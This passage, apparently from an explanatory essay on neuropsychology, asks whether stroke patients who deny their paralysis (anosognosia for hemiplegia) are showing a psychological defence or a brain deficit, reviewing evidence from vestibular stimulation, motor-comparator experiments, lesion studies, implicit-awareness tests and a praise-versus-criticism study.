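The symptoms that improve alongside awareness are more informative. Vocat and colleagues compared each patient's scores at three days and at one week. Patients whose awareness improved most also tended to recover more of their sense of limb position, their attention to the left side, their vision on one side, and their knowledge of where they were and what day it was. The correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.44, and could partly reflect general brain recovery. Still, a deficit account predicts this link, which defence alone does not explain.

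Vocat and colleagues also asked patients what they remembered of the stroke. Only 35% described the onset of their symptoms adequately. One recalled "difficulties walking", although witnesses had seen the patient fall to the ground. Only 26% mentioned an emotional reaction, and 63% had not thought that anything was wrong with their nervous system. If these memories are accurate, many patients were unaware before they had any diagnosis to fear. But the memories may be inaccurate, because they date from a time when the patients' brains were failing, and a supporter of the defence explanation could say that the patients' calm was a defence.

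### Paralysis without brain damage

Damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord can also paralyse a limb, and this may be as disabling and frightening as a stroke. If fear were enough to cause denial, some of these patients should insist that the limb works. Vocat and colleagues write that anosognosia almost never accompanies such disorders. They offer this as a clinical observation and give no count, but a patient who claimed to be moving an arm with severed nerves would be hard to overlook.

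This is the clearest evidence against a pure defence account, because the threat is similar but there is no brain damage. It is much weaker evidence against the accounts of Schilder and of Weinstein and Kahn, but those accounts still need brain damage to explain why some patients make claims that anyone in the room can see are false.

### Cold water in the ear

In caloric vestibular stimulation, doctors run cold water into the ear canal to stimulate the inner ear's balance organ. Cold water in the left ear makes the eyes drift left by reflex, and it can briefly help patients with neglect notice things on that side. Cappa and colleagues reported in 1987 that it could also make patients aware of their paralysis. Beschin and colleagues (2012) point out that the neglect improved at the same time. According to Pia and Berti, patients admit the paralysis for a few minutes and then deny it again.

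The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran tried this with a patient known as BM. *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (Ramachandran, 1995) reports that after the cold water she said she was paralysed and had been continuously for several days. Her second statement is surprising because, if the water had only allowed her to notice the arm for the first time, she should not have known how long it had been paralysed.

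Both sides have cited the result as support. Ramachandran wrote that a "repressed" memory had come to the surface, which sounds like Schilder or Freud. On this reading, BM had registered the paralysis all along, but something had kept the knowledge out of her conscious mind. Yet in the same paper he concluded from the tasks patients chose to attempt that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile unless BM differed from the other patients or the knowledge was stored where it could not affect her choices.

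Alcohol and sedatives change what people are willing to admit, and a motive depends on the brain as much as a sensation does. Cold water might likewise weaken a defence by acting on the parts of the brain that regulate emotion. Pia and Berti therefore conclude too quickly that a physical procedure should have no effect on a psychological defence.

Stimulating the vestibular system with cold water in the ear also relieves other symptoms, which is a better argument for a deficit. In *Temporary Remission of Left Hemianesthesia after Vestibular Stimulation*, Vallar and colleagues (1990) tested three patients with neglect and loss of feeling on the left side. After the stimulation, the feeling briefly returned and the neglect eased. It is implausible that these patients had lost feeling to protect themselves from distress. If the same procedure also briefly relieves unawareness of paralysis, the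 simplest explanation is that all three symptoms come partly from impaired access to information about the left side of the body.

A patient with left-hemisphere damage fits the same explanation. He was ambidextrous and had severe neglect of the right side as well as anosognosia for right-sided paralysis. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* (Ronchi et al., 2013) reports that the neglect and anosognosia both improved dramatically after the treatment, while his other deficits, including problems with language and skilled movement, did not change. According to Simioni and colleagues, he went from complete denial to mentioning the paralysis unprompted, and stayed aware of it for two days. If the treatment had only made him more alert or cooperative, his language would probably have improved too.

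This view does not explain BM's remark about the past several days, but explaining it does not require a motive. Her brain may have stored information about the paralysis that she could not reach while her attention was so strongly biased to the right. She may also have guessed when the paralysis began, from finding that her arm was paralysed and knowing that she had been in hospital for days. To show that a defence was involved, Ramachandran would have needed evidence that BM could not reach the knowledge *because* it was painful. It would have been such evidence if, for example, the water had restored her awareness of distressing facts about the left side of her body but not of neutral ones.

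### Later studies of personality

Later studies have not found the rigid, over-conscientious personality that Weinstein and Kahn described, which counts against it as the cause of denial. Vocat and colleagues cite three studies from the 1990s, by Levine, by Starkstein, and by Small and Ellis, that found no distinctive personality before the stroke. Azouvi and Peskine add that nobody has reproduced the finding that these patients had relied on denial before they fell ill.

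Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate their mood, anxiety and worries in the first days after the stroke and again at one week, when they also filled in a standard questionnaire on optimism. None of the scores was related to unawareness of paralysis, and the correlation with optimism was only 0.13. So general optimism does not seem to explain the patients' hopefulness about the arm.

In the first days, nurses rated unaware patients as more passive, less worried and less interested in their care than aware patients. A successful defence would have this effect, because keeping bad news out of mind is supposed to prevent distress. But patients who do not know they are paralysed also have less to worry about, so the ratings fit either account.

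The negative results have limits too. Only 44 patients took part in Vocat's second session, and a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect of personality. The questionnaires also relied on self-description by people whose judgement of themselves was in doubt, the problem that had led Weinstein and Kahn to ask relatives. Optimism also differs from the trait Weinstein and Kahn had in mind, since a man who thinks of illness as a moral failure may be a lifelong pessimist. The later studies do not support Weinstein and Kahn's claim, but they do not rule out a weaker link between personality and denial.

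### What role is left for a motive?

A wish not to know is not enough to cause anosognosia. People paralysed by nerve damage have as much reason to wish not to know as patients with anosognosia do, but they almost never deny their paralysis. Patients often fail to notice their paralysis during the Wada test, even though they have very little reason to wish not to know about it. These comparisons do not depend on the disputed rates for left-sided damage or on how one interprets BM's memory.

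The neurological findings leave open whether motives also affect awareness after brain damage. Vocat and colleagues say their results do not exclude a contribution from emotion and motivation. Eight of their patients had the worst possible score for sensing the position of the left arm, yet mentioned their weakness without prompting. Another patient could sense the arm's position almost perfectly and was still unaware of the paralysis. So losing that sense does not by itself determine who is unaware. The patients may have differed in other damage, or in how much they could bear to know.

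## What might be broken in the brain of a patient who does not know he is paralysed?

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine proposed the discovery theory of anosognosia, in which patients have to infer their paralysis from what they see, feel and fail to do, because they do not feel it directly. He based the theory on cases like that of someone who wakes up with a numb arm and may notice only when reaching for the alarm clock.

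If a stroke takes away a patient's sense of where his arm is, he gets no signal that it has stayed still. He could still work out that it is paralysed from a dropped cup or a nurse's remark, but only if he notices such clues, remembers them and can reason from them. If the stroke has also impaired his attention or reasoning, he may go on believing that his arm works. This explanation doesn't require a motive for denial, because he already held that belief before the stroke.

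Vocat and colleagues found that unawareness of paralysis was more common in patients with a combination of deficits. Three days after the stroke, 14 of 18 patients with both marked neglect and a marked loss of position sense were at least partly unaware of their paralysis, compared with 8 of 16 patients with only one of these deficits and 2 of 14 with neither.

Neglect, like a loss of position sense, does not determine which patients are unaware of their paralysis. One patient in the study had severe neglect but was fully aware of his paralysis, while another showed no neglect on four tests but claimed that he could move a severely paralysed arm normally. Most patients with neglect still deny the paralysis when the examiner moves the arm to their right, where they can attend to it.

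General confusion is not enough to explain the unawareness either. Disoriented patients tended to be less aware, but scores on tests of mental flexibility and verbal fluency were unrelated to awareness. If poor reasoning keeps patients from noticing their paralysis, the failure must be more specific than anything these tests measure. Discovery theory can explain why a patient might not realise that his arm is paralysed, but not the false experience of a patient who says he has just touched the doctor's hand with it.

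### Intention and comparison

Two other accounts start from a standard model of how the brain controls movement, described in Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will look and feel. A system called the comparator checks this prediction against signals from the eyes and limb. If they differ enough, it produces an error signal and the person notices that something has gone wrong. Healthy people rely heavily on the prediction and often don't notice small deviations from the movement they intended.

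In Kenneth Heilman's feedforward account, the patient has lost the intention to move the paralysed arm. Without that intention, the brain issues no command and predicts no movement, so the comparator works normally but has no prediction to compare with the arm's stillness. The arm seems no more paralysed to the patient than a resting arm does to anyone else, so there is no alarming signal that the patient could be motivated to suppress.

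Anna Berti and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the patient still intends to move and predicts the movement, but that the stroke has damaged the comparator. On their account, no error signal corrects the prediction, so the patient takes it for the movement. This account does not need a motive either, because the patient comes to believe he has moved in much the same way as a healthy person does. Chris Frith and colleagues had earlier proposed that the intention survives but that the brain receives too little information about the limb to detect the failure.

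The accounts therefore differ on whether an anosognosic patient tries to move the paralysed arm when asked. The comparator account also explains why some patients report movements that never happened, which is hard to understand if they never intended to move.

### Muscle activity during attempted movement

Some muscles near the trunk can still contract when the arm is paralysed, so researchers have used them to detect an attempt to move. In 1994 Gold, Heilman and colleagues recorded from the chest muscles, which normally contract on both sides when a person squeezes with either hand. One anosognosic patient contracted both sides when he squeezed with his good hand and neither when asked to squeeze with the weak one. The comparison participants contracted both sides with either hand. Heilman's account predicts this result. Berti's group questioned the diagnosis, however, because the patient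 could apparently still squeeze a little with the weak hand.

Other recordings suggest that anosognosic patients can still intend to move a paralysed arm. Hildebrandt and Zieger found muscle activity in the paralysed arm of a 59-year-old anosognosic woman when they asked her to use it or to imagine moving it. Berti's group found that a muscle at the back of the neck became active when an anosognosic patient tried to reach with the left arm, as it did in a patient who was aware of the paralysis and in a healthy person. Each study tested only one anosognosic patient, so lost intention could still explain some cases.

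Asking patients to try to move the paralysed arm can also make them more aware of the paralysis. Adair and colleagues tested four people who had become unaware of their paralysis during a Wada test. Three became more aware after trying to move the arm, and the fourth only after also seeing the result. Heilman's account can explain the first three if the request to move supplied the missing intention. The fourth patient seems to have had trouble detecting the failure to move.

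A young man known as NS, who was still anosognosic more than a year after a head injury, fits neither account neatly. Asked to lift his paralysed arm and leg, he strained hard and then said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". He had evidently intended to move and noticed that no movement followed, but this awareness did not last.

### Lines and circles

When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the plans for the two hands interfere. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, used this effect to test whether anosognosic patients plan movements that the paralysed hand cannot make. They blindfolded participants and asked them to draw vertical lines with the right hand, either alone or while drawing circles with the left.

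All three anosognosic patients drew bulging lines when they were also supposed to be drawing circles, and the effect was about as large as in ten healthy people. It did not appear in five patients who knew they were paralysed, or in two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it. Imagining the circles did not reliably bend the lines in any group, so the anosognosic patients were doing more than picturing the movement.

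One of the three patients had severe loss of feeling on the left side and another had none, which again suggests that sensory loss is not the key factor. In *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, Garbarini and Pia (2013) describe a similar result for timing. Anosognosic patients reached an easy target more slowly with the good hand when they were also trying to reach a difficult one with the paralysed hand.

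These experiments are strong evidence that at least some anosognosic patients actually intend to move, and do not just say so. The experiments do not show that the comparator is broken. A patient who believes that his arm works, for whatever reason, will try to use it, while one who knows that it is paralysed may not bother. The aware patients had also been paralysed for between 25 and 60 days, which gave them time to get used to it. Planning may therefore be a result of unawareness rather than part of its cause, and a patient whose belief comes from a psychological defence might draw the same ovals.

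### The rubber hand

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, looked more directly at how intending to move affects what patients believe they have done. They showed four anosognosic and four aware patients a realistic rubber hand, which the patients took for their own left hand. They told the patients to move the hand, told them that an experimenter would move it, or gave them no reason to expect a movement. They then asked the patients whether the hand had moved.

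When the rubber hand stayed still, the anosognosic patients were more likely to say that it had moved if they had meant to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they readily acknowledged that it had not moved. Patients who knew they were paralysed answered the same way in both conditions. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that neglect cannot explain the errors, because the patients could see that a hand in the same place was still when they had not intended to move it. A general inability to notice contradictions cannot explain the errors either.

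The experiment shows that the patient's intention to move matters, but not why. The comparator account fits the result well, since the patient's own prediction seems to override what he sees. A psychological defence could also produce this result, because a still hand means paralysis, and so is bad news, only if the patient himself tried to move it.

In another experiment, Jenkinson and colleagues asked patients which half of a two-coloured handle the thumb of their paralysed hand would touch if they grasped it. They compared the answers with how the patients grasped the handle with their good hand. The answers were about 80% accurate in both the eight anosognosic patients and the ten who were aware of their paralysis. Anosognosic patients can therefore still represent movements of the paralysed arm, but this ability alone does not cause unawareness, since aware patients have it too.

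### Where the damage lies

Lesion studies most often point to the insula, a region folded deep inside the side of the brain that helps combine bodily and emotional signals, and the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Berti's group found damage in premotor areas that they believe also act as the comparator. Vocat and colleagues linked unawareness in the first three days after a stroke mainly to damage in the front part of the insula and nearby tissue. Unawareness a week later was also associated with damage to the premotor cortex and to regions involved in memory and emotion. Insula damage may be enough to make a patient unaware at first, while wider damage keeps him from discovering his paralysis.

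Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared 95 anosognosic patients with 79 aware ones, all with right-hemisphere strokes. They estimated which long-range connections each lesion had cut by laying it over a map of the connections in healthy brains. Unawareness was associated with damage to the insula and two other regions, and with disconnection in networks for planning movement, for noticing important events, and for emotion and memory. The damage and the disconnections together predicted unawareness best. After adjusting for neglect, memory and lesion size, the researchers concluded that unawareness requires both a failure to monitor movement and trouble updating beliefs.

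*Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) compared 28 anosognosic patients with 35 aware ones. No region was damaged more often in the anosognosic patients, but their insula and other regions outside the movement system were more disconnected. This evidence is weaker because the researchers traced the anosognosic patients' lesions from pictures in journals, and because 22 of these patients had neglect, compared with 12 of the aware ones. Some of the disconnection may therefore cause neglect rather than unawareness.

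A single comparator could not explain why a patient admits weakness in his leg but not in his arm. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that there may be several comparators, each monitoring one function and perhaps sharing the brain tissue that controls it. *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex* (Monai, 2023) offers some support. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis were each associated with damage specific to the lost function, but both also involved disconnection in regions that control attention.

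### Excuses, corrections and changing answers

Some patients make excuses for the arm instead of claiming to have moved it. Kennepohl cites one who was asked to lift his arm and replied, "I'm not Superman!", and another who was asked to clap and said that he was not in the theatre. Others blame arthritis or a fall, or say that they do not feel like moving. A broken comparator explains why a patient might falsely believe he has moved, but a patient who believes that needs no excuse, so these patients seem to have registered that the arm stayed still. Their excuses do not prove a motive, since Geschwind's police officer also invented explanations without one, but something besides the comparator must be broken.

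A faulty comparator also does not easily explain why patients resist correction. A comparator checks a movement as it happens, but a patient who falls out of bed or cannot tie a shoelace has plenty of time to think about it afterwards. Three days after the stroke, 69% of the patients tested by Vocat and colleagues overrated what they could do with the left hand or both hands before trying. This fell to 54% just after they had tried and to 47% a quarter of an hour later. At one week, about half overrated themselves whether they were asked before or after trying. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* suggests that some patients have a separate difficulty in revising beliefs.

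One woman with severe anosognosia suddenly and permanently recognised that she was paralysed after watching a video of her own examination. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest it helped that she was not trying to move while she watched, so her intention to move could not mislead her. This fits the comparator account, but she must often have seen her arm lying still when she was not trying to move it, and that had not made her aware of the paralysis.

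Patients can also contradict themselves. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, note that a patient may answer accurately at one moment and be unaware again shortly afterwards. Some patients who overrate their own abilities answer more realistically when asked how well the examiner would manage in their condition. Both questions require the same knowledge of the patient's arm, so a patient who answers only one correctly cannot simply lack that knowledge.

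## What evidence shows that emotion still matters?

Some patients judge what the examiner could do in their condition more realistically than what they could do themselves, and emotion may be one reason. *Anosognosia for plegia* (Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith, 2004) reports this difference among 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia, who rated from 0 to 10 how well they, or the examiner in their condition, would manage tasks such as tying a knot. According to *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015), between 15 and 50% of the anosognosic patients with right-hemisphere damage overrated themselves more than they overrated the examiner. These patients could have a motive to overrate themselves, because only the question about themselves requires them to admit something painful.

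Marcel and colleagues proposed instead that these patients have split awareness, so they can use what they know about the paralysis to answer one question but not the other. This explanation does not require a wish to avoid the truth. A patient thinking about his own arm has a ready answer from a lifetime of using it, but he has to work out the answer when he imagines the examiner in a hospital bed with a bad arm.

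### Other people's views and other people's arms

Besharati tried a similar comparison with 17 anosognosic and 17 aware patients. They answered ten questions about their own movement, once from their own point of view and once as they thought their physiotherapist would answer. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating less awareness. The anosognosic patients' median score fell from 59 to 46 when they took the physiotherapist's point of view. The aware patients' median fell from 8 to 5, which was not a significant difference. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, the 2022 journal version of the experiment, reports that the anosognosic patients' improvement also appeared in analyses of individual patients.

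The improvement was modest, since a score of 46 is far from that of a patient who knows he is paralysed. A patient can also know what the physiotherapist believes without agreeing. One of Besharati's patients, ED, accepted that she must have had a stroke because the doctors were the experts, but added that she was "not so sure". Marcel's question avoids this problem because it is about what the examiner could do, not what the examiner believes.

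If patients deny paralysis only to protect themselves, they should easily recognise it in other people. Besharati describes a case from 1988 that fits this prediction. House and Hodges showed an anosognosic woman photographs of people with and without disabilities, and she correctly picked out those who had trouble moving. When they asked which person was most like her, she chose someone in a wheelchair.

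Other patients do not fit the prediction. In 2011 Moro and colleagues asked 11 anosognosic patients to rate their own abilities and those of a paralysed patient seated in front of them. Seven were unaware of both people's paralysis, and four were unaware only of their own. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran had earlier found that two of three anosognosic patients denied the paralysis of someone sitting next to them in a wheelchair. A general difficulty in judging paralysis is the simpler explanation for these denials, although a defence could extend to another paralysed patient, who may be an uncomfortable reminder. The four patients who were wrong only about themselves are better candidates for a defence, but split awareness would explain their answers equally well.

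### Slower responses to words about disability

Patients can also reveal, without being asked, what they have registered about their impairments. For example, Langer and Bogousslavsky note that some deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb. A patient may avoid a task for many reasons, so two research teams measured reaction times instead.

In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) measured how much words associated with paralysis distracted patients from another task. Patients who were aware of their paralysis responded faster when the words were threatening, while anosognosic patients responded more slowly. The researchers attributed the slowing to associations the patients had learned since becoming disabled. They concluded that anosognosic patients are implicitly aware of their paralysis, and noted that psychologists had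 previously described this pattern of responses as repression.

*Implicit Selective Attention*, a review of attention research, explains the slowing without repression, attributing it to a system deep in the brain that prioritizes whatever recent experience has made important, whether or not the person is aware of it. Words about disability become important to stroke patients who spend their days among nurses and wheelchairs. This explains why the words distracted anosognosic patients, but not why they had the opposite effect on aware patients, who had presumably learned similar associations.

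*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues, 2010) compared seven anosognosic patients with seven aware ones. The patients heard sentences with the last word missing and had to supply a word that did not fit, which meant suppressing the obvious ending. Some sentences were about disability, some were unpleasant for other reasons, and some were neutral. The patients also rated, on another occasion, how relevant each sentence was to themselves.

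The anosognosic patients were slower than the aware ones on the sentences about disability. Other unpleasant sentences did not slow them as much, so the delay was not just a reaction to unpleasant subjects. Yet they said that the sentences about disability had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this contrast individually. The seventh had more damage to the brain's outer layer, including areas that help plan movement, so perhaps that patient had registered less about the paralysis.

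These results are good evidence that some information about the paralysis gets into memory even though patients deny being paralysed. They are much weaker evidence about why that information doesn't reach awareness. In King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), a news release about the study, Fotopoulou said the findings had implications for how people come to forget motor failures "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously". But the slowing does not show a purpose. A patient who believes that his arm works, and has also stored evidence that it does not, may take longer to deal with a sentence that relates to both. That conflict would slow him down whether or not the truth was painful. The journal article offers an explanation that doesn't involve psychological defence, in which damage to the insula prevents the stored information from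 becoming part of what the patient consciously feels and believes about his body.

### Can anosognosic patients feel distress?

Some researchers have suggested that anosognosic patients are calm because the right hemisphere specialises in negative emotions, and damage to it leaves patients less able to feel them. If so, these patients would not need a defence against distress, because they would feel little of it.

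Patients' own reports seem to support this idea. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) gave eight anosognosic and eight aware patients a standard depression questionnaire. The anosognosic patients averaged 2.9 points and the aware patients averaged 8.0, the usual cutoff for possible depression.

Other evidence suggests that anosognosic patients can still feel distress. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) cites several studies in which patients felt both positive and negative emotions, including *Negative emotions and anosognosia* (Turnbull, Evans and Owen, 2005). Some patients hate the paralysed limb. Weinstein and Kahn had also described patients who seemed indifferent to their paralysis but were exasperated by trivial disappointments.

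A defence could produce this pattern by redirecting distress from the paralysis to something safer. But a patient who did not know about his paralysis could also get angry about a cold lunch. These studies are therefore stronger evidence against a general loss of negative emotion than for a defence.

### Grief before and after awareness

More suggestive observations come from psychotherapy. In 2000 Kaplan-Solms and Solms described patients who were otherwise consistently unaware of their paralysis but briefly acknowledged it and became depressed when they talked about loss in therapy. This happened particularly when the loss seemed unrelated to the disability. *Restoring awareness* adds that some patients suddenly broke down in tears and then temporarily became aware of the paralysis.

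If a patient discovers that he is paralysed and then weeps, the grief needs no special explanation, but if he weeps over some other loss and then admits that he is paralysed, the emotion may have helped to bring about the awareness. Psychoanalysts can say that the therapy weakened a defence, but a sad mood might also make other sad facts easier to recall, including facts about the arm that the patient had stored but was not using. Case reports cannot rule out coincidence, since awareness fluctuates anyway and a therapist who expects a link is more likely to remember the sessions that show one.

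When patients watch themselves on video, distress tends to come after awareness. One woman permanently recognised her paralysis after watching only 90 seconds of her own examination. *Restoring awareness* reports that her depression score was above average afterwards, while her other test results had not changed. It seems she had not been depressed about the paralysis earlier because she had not known about it.

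ED's recovery was slower and more painful. Besharati scored ED's unawareness from 0 to 10 before and after showing her a two-minute video in which she failed to move her left arm. The score fell from 8 to 4.5. ED said that moving was hard and sometimes upsetting, and that she was afraid of losing the use of her arms. She then began avoiding further questions with excuses about everyday chores, and Besharati stopped the questioning to comfort her.

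Five days later ED was as unaware as before. After a second viewing her score fell to 1, and she cried because she could not move her arm. The next day her score was back up to 5, although she remembered the session and could describe what she had realised and how she had felt. She eventually became fully aware that her arm was paralysed, but she still insisted that she could walk. "There is nothing wrong with my body, it's the chair," she said. Three more sessions, with added footage of her failing to move her leg, again led to tears and partial relapses. By 58 days after the stroke she acknowledged both paralyses, and she still did at 82 days.

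ED's excuses and relapses look like attempts to escape painful knowledge. She had not simply forgotten the video, since she remembered it on a day when she was again partly unaware. But anyone might change the subject after learning that they cannot move an arm, and someone who avoids talking about a paralysis may still be aware of it. Some researchers also find that anosognosic patients have difficulty revising their beliefs, which could explain ED's relapses. The video of her arm did not make her aware that her leg was also paralysed, and she recognised this only after the researchers showed it to her. That fits a lack of usable information about each limb, although a defender of the motivational view could say that losing the ability to walk was harder for her to accept.

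### Praise, criticism and a paralysed arm

To test whether emotion can change awareness, researchers need to change a patient's emotion without giving the patient new information about the arm. Besharati and colleagues did this in 2014 with the same eight anosognosic and eight aware patients who had filled in the depression questionnaire. All had left-sided paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, which had happened on average less than three weeks earlier.

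The researchers used a standard sentence-completion test with an easy part and a hard part. In the easy part, patients supplied the obvious last word, such as "school" for a sentence about a rich child who attended a private one. The examiner praised them with remarks like "Excellent work". After a half-hour break, they did the hard part, which required a word with no connection to the sentence. The examiner now criticised them with remarks like "You are not doing very well on this task". Both groups did do worse on the hard part, so the criticism was believable, and no patient reported suspecting a trick. The researchers explained the trick to them afterwards.

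Immediately before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their movement. For example, the examiner asked whether they could wave with the left hand, told them to do it, and then asked whether they had. Each answer scored 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness or 1 for unawareness. The researchers used four versions of the questions so that patients could not learn the right answers.

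After criticism, the anosognosic patients' awareness improved by an average of 2.55 points out of 7, compared with 0.75 for the aware patients. After praise, awareness fell by an average of about half a point across both groups. Before the criticism, one woman said "I can move my arm, no problem" and insisted that she had just clapped. Afterward, she said that the arm felt weak, tried to tie a knot, and admitted that she could not do it.

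The feedback also changed how patients felt. On a scale from 0 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), they averaged 3.83 after praise and 2.17 after criticism, and the difference was similar in both groups. This is further evidence that anosognosic patients can feel bad about themselves. But the change in awareness did not last. When the researchers repeated an earlier assessment one to three days after the experiment, the patients were no more aware than at the start.

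Praise always came first in the main experiment, so patients might have become more aware after criticism only because they had answered the questions more often. The researchers therefore tested two more anosognosic women, aged 82 and 90, in the reverse order. Their awareness improved by 5 and 3.5 points after criticism. After praise, neither improved significantly more than the aware patients had. This is a small sample, but the improvements after criticism were large and came before any praise, so practice is an unlikely explanation.

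Another three patients, one of them anosognosic, took extra tests to see whether criticism made them more aware or attentive in general. Their neglect did not improve, and one form of it became slightly worse in two of them. The anosognosic patient became no more aware of how neglect had spoiled her drawings. Besharati and colleagues suggest that the effect may be specific to awareness of movement, but one anosognosic patient is very weak evidence for that.

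The comparison between the two main groups is also weaker than it looks. Aware patients had little room to improve because most of their answers were already right, and the researchers excluded one aware patient whose change was unusually large. Comparing praise with criticism in the anosognosic patients is more useful, but that comparison is based on only eight people.

Another problem is that, even with the order reversed, the examiner always criticised patients on the hard task and praised them on the easy one. No group received neutral remarks, and none went without remarks. Patients may have become more aware because they had struggled with the task, regardless of what the examiner said. The hard task also made them practise holding back their first answer, which might help someone whose first answer to "Can you move your left arm?" is yes. Researchers could separate these explanations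 by praising some patients on the hard task and criticising others.

Besharati and colleagues also examined brain scans from 15 of the 16 patients. Awareness improved less after criticism in patients with damage to the front of the insula, to nearby white matter, or to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that contributes to movement and to learning from errors. These locations make sense if patients have to register a bad feeling and use it to revise a belief. But the sample is very small for this kind of analysis, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

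### Who predicted that criticism would help?

Besharati and colleagues expected criticism to improve awareness. They reasoned that anosognosic patients can no longer judge their condition from their own bodily signals, and that being made to feel bad about themselves by another person might partly make up for that loss. Mixed accounts build on this idea.

A simple defence account would more naturally predict the opposite. If patients deny paralysis to cope with stress, as Weinstein and Kahn believed, criticism should add to that stress and strengthen the denial, while praise might make them secure enough to acknowledge the paralysis. A supporter of the defence account could reply that criticism overcame the denial, as talk of loss seemed to do in psychotherapy. Besharati and colleagues point out that the defence account could explain either result, so the one they found does little to support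 it.

Two members of the team, Fotopoulou and Solms, took a more favourable view of defence in *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, written with Turnbull and published in the same volume of the journal. They count implicit awareness, the effects of psychotherapy and the difference between patients' answers to first- and third-person questions as evidence for defence. All three are compatible with defence, but split awareness or trouble revising beliefs can also explain them.

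The experiment is also hard to explain by missing sensation or a broken comparator alone. Criticizing how a patient completed a sentence gives him no information about his arm and does not repair the system that monitors it. If the criticism improved his answers about the arm, he must already have had some information about the paralysis, or been able to get it by trying to move, and the criticism must have made him more willing or better able to use it.

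The patient may not have been hiding from that information. Someone who has just heard that he is doing badly may lose confidence in general and answer the next question more carefully. The small improvement among aware patients is consistent with this. The criticism also did not make admitting paralysis less painful or more rewarding, so it did not directly test whether a motive was keeping patients unaware.

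## How do mixed accounts combine emotion with brain damage?

Researchers who think emotion contributes to anosognosia now think brain damage does too, but they disagree about how the two combine. Some think the stroke leaves the patient unable to bear the news of his paralysis. Others think it removes the unease that would have made him check his arm. In two other accounts, the main fault is in how patients form and correct beliefs, and emotion can make it worse.

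### Too much distress or too little unease

*Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* gives the account closest to Weinstein and Kahn's. Healthy people can usually calm themselves after bad news, or think about it in a way that makes it bearable. Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms argue that damage to the right hemisphere can impair this ability, at least in some patients, who then rely on a psychological defence instead. As Gainotti explains the idea, these patients deny their deficits because they find unpleasant emotions overwhelmingly hard to tolerate.

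This emotion-regulation account could explain why people paralysed by nerve damage almost never deny their paralysis, since they can still regulate their emotions. But it assumes that the right hemisphere is especially important for regulating emotion. Turnbull, Fotopoulou and Solms call this well established, whereas Turnbull and Salas (2021), in *The Neuropsychology of Emotion and Emotion Regulation*, say that whether emotion depends more on one hemisphere is a central debate in research on brain damage. They think researchers should also consider how deep in the brain the damage lies.

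In 2004, the neurologist Patrik Vuilleumier proposed almost the reverse: that anosognosic patients have too little emotional drive to respond to uncertainty, rather than a strong drive to deny what they have noticed. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Caronna, 2011) summarises his account's three steps: Appreciation, Belief and Check. Someone who wakes with a numb arm first appreciates that it feels odd. She then falls back on a belief, perhaps that she has slept on it. If she still feels uneasy, she checks by looking at the arm and trying to move it.

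A stroke can impair Appreciation by removing feeling in the arm or attention to the left side. On Vuilleumier's account, a patient who feels doubtful can still check, so this loss need not cause anosognosia. Anosognosia arises if the stroke has also damaged the emotional and error-detecting circuits that produce the doubt. Vuilleumier compared this with obsessive-compulsive disorder in reverse. A person with that disorder may keep going back to the stove because the doubt persists, while the anosognosic patient calmly accepts an incomplete picture of his condition.

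Vuilleumier had little evidence that patients lack this unease. Some studies had found that anosognosic patients reported less fear and were worse at recognising emotion in faces and voices, but his claim that they rarely seem surprised or doubtful was based on clinical impression. Because these patients can feel distress about other things, his account holds only if the stroke dulled a particular kind of feeling, the sense that something is wrong and needs looking into.

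On the emotion-regulation account, making a patient more uneasy should strengthen his denial, while on Vuilleumier's account it should prompt him to check. Besharati and colleagues found that patients improved after criticism, which fits Vuilleumier's account better, though the patients had also just struggled with a hard task. A more direct test would record bodily signs of emotion, such as sweating, when the arm fails to move. If the patient reacted strongly and then denied the failure, that would suggest he had something to shut out. If he did not react, his denial would be less likely to be a defence.

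### Old beliefs and weak signals

In *Time to get rid of the 'Modular' in neuropsychology*, Fotopoulou bases her account on predictive coding, a theory of how the whole brain works. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the differences between predicted and actual input, called prediction errors, to correct its beliefs. It gives more weight to errors that it treats as reliable, much as a driver believes the fuel gauge over her own guess unless the gauge has been sticking lately.

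A stroke patient's belief that his left arm works rests on decades of experience. If the signals that contradict this belief are weak, or if his brain treats them as unreliable, he keeps the belief. In the comparator account, the brain also compares predictions with feedback, but only for movement. Fotopoulou extends the idea to beliefs in general. Her account therefore covers both the patient who thinks he has just moved his arm and the one who says "Of course, I can walk".

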